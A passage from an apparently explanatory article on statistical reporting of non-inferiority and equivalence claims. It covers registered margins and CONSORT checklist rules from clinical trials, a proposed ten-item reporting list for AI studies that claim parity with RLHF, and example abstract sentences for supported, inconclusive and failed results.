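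In the five trials that gave a margin both at registration and in the publication, the two were the same, so the figures above do not show that researchers changed their margins. But Reinaud and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 9% of publications gave a different margin from the protocol submitted to an ethics committee. Without a dated record of the margin, outsiders can't tell which trials had theirs changed.

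Machine learning has no comparable registration requirement, so it would be hard to count how many margins were fixed in advance. Researchers can still register a plan voluntarily. *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, for example, has a registered plan.

### CONSORT and a reporting list for AI studies

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, 2025) is the main reporting standard for randomized trials. Under this standard, authors should state whether the trial tests superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence, report important changes made after it started, and give each effect with a measure of its precision. They must also account for patients who dropped out and describe both treatments as patients actually received them.

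Non-inferiority and equivalence trials have an additional checklist. EQUATOR Network's *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2013) describes its last revision, which appeared in 2012. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* tells researchers to use the existing version until its authors have aligned it with the new standard. The extra rules ask authors to:

- identify the trial as a non-inferiority or equivalence trial, and explain why they chose that design
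- state the margin and the reason for it
- say whether the patients, the reference treatment and the outcomes resemble those in the trials that showed the reference treatment to work
- say whether they used the margin to calculate the sample size
- say whether the confidence interval is one-sided or two-sided, and preferably show it in a figure with the margin
- interpret the result in terms of the non-inferiority or equivalence hypothesis, and justify any switch to a superiority claim.

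Most of these rules carry over to AI with small changes. A report of a parity claim should contain the following:

1. The type of claim (non-inferiority or equivalence), and whether it concerns two finished models or two training methods.
2. The margin, the reason for it, and a dated record that shows when the authors fixed it.
3. The reference method's version, settings and tuning budget, next to those of the test method.
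4. Evidence that the reference method beats the starting model in the same evaluation.
5. The number of runs, questions and raters, and the calculation behind these numbers.
6. The result of every run and every planned benchmark, including failed runs and missing answers.
7. A two-sided interval for the difference, with the sources of variation it covers.
8. Any change to the plan, and the reason.
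9. The total cost of each method, including data and tuning.
10. The loss since the original reference method, if the current reference is itself a cheaper replacement.

The abstract then needs only a sentence or two about the result. With a 2-point margin, it could read as follows:

- Supported: "Over eight runs of each method, the cheaper method scored 0.3 points lower than RLHF (95% interval −1.4 to +0.8), so it is non-inferior at our preset 2-point margin."
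- Inconclusive: "The cheaper method scored 0.9 points lower than RLHF (95% interval −2.6 to +0.8), so we cannot rule out a loss larger than our preset 2-point margin."
- Failed: "The cheaper method scored 3.1 points lower than RLHF (95% interval −4.0 to −2.2), so its loss exceeds our preset 2-point margin."

If the interval ran from −1.6 to −0.4, the sentence would have to include both findings: "The cheaper method is worse than RLHF by about 1 point, but by less than our preset 2-point margin."
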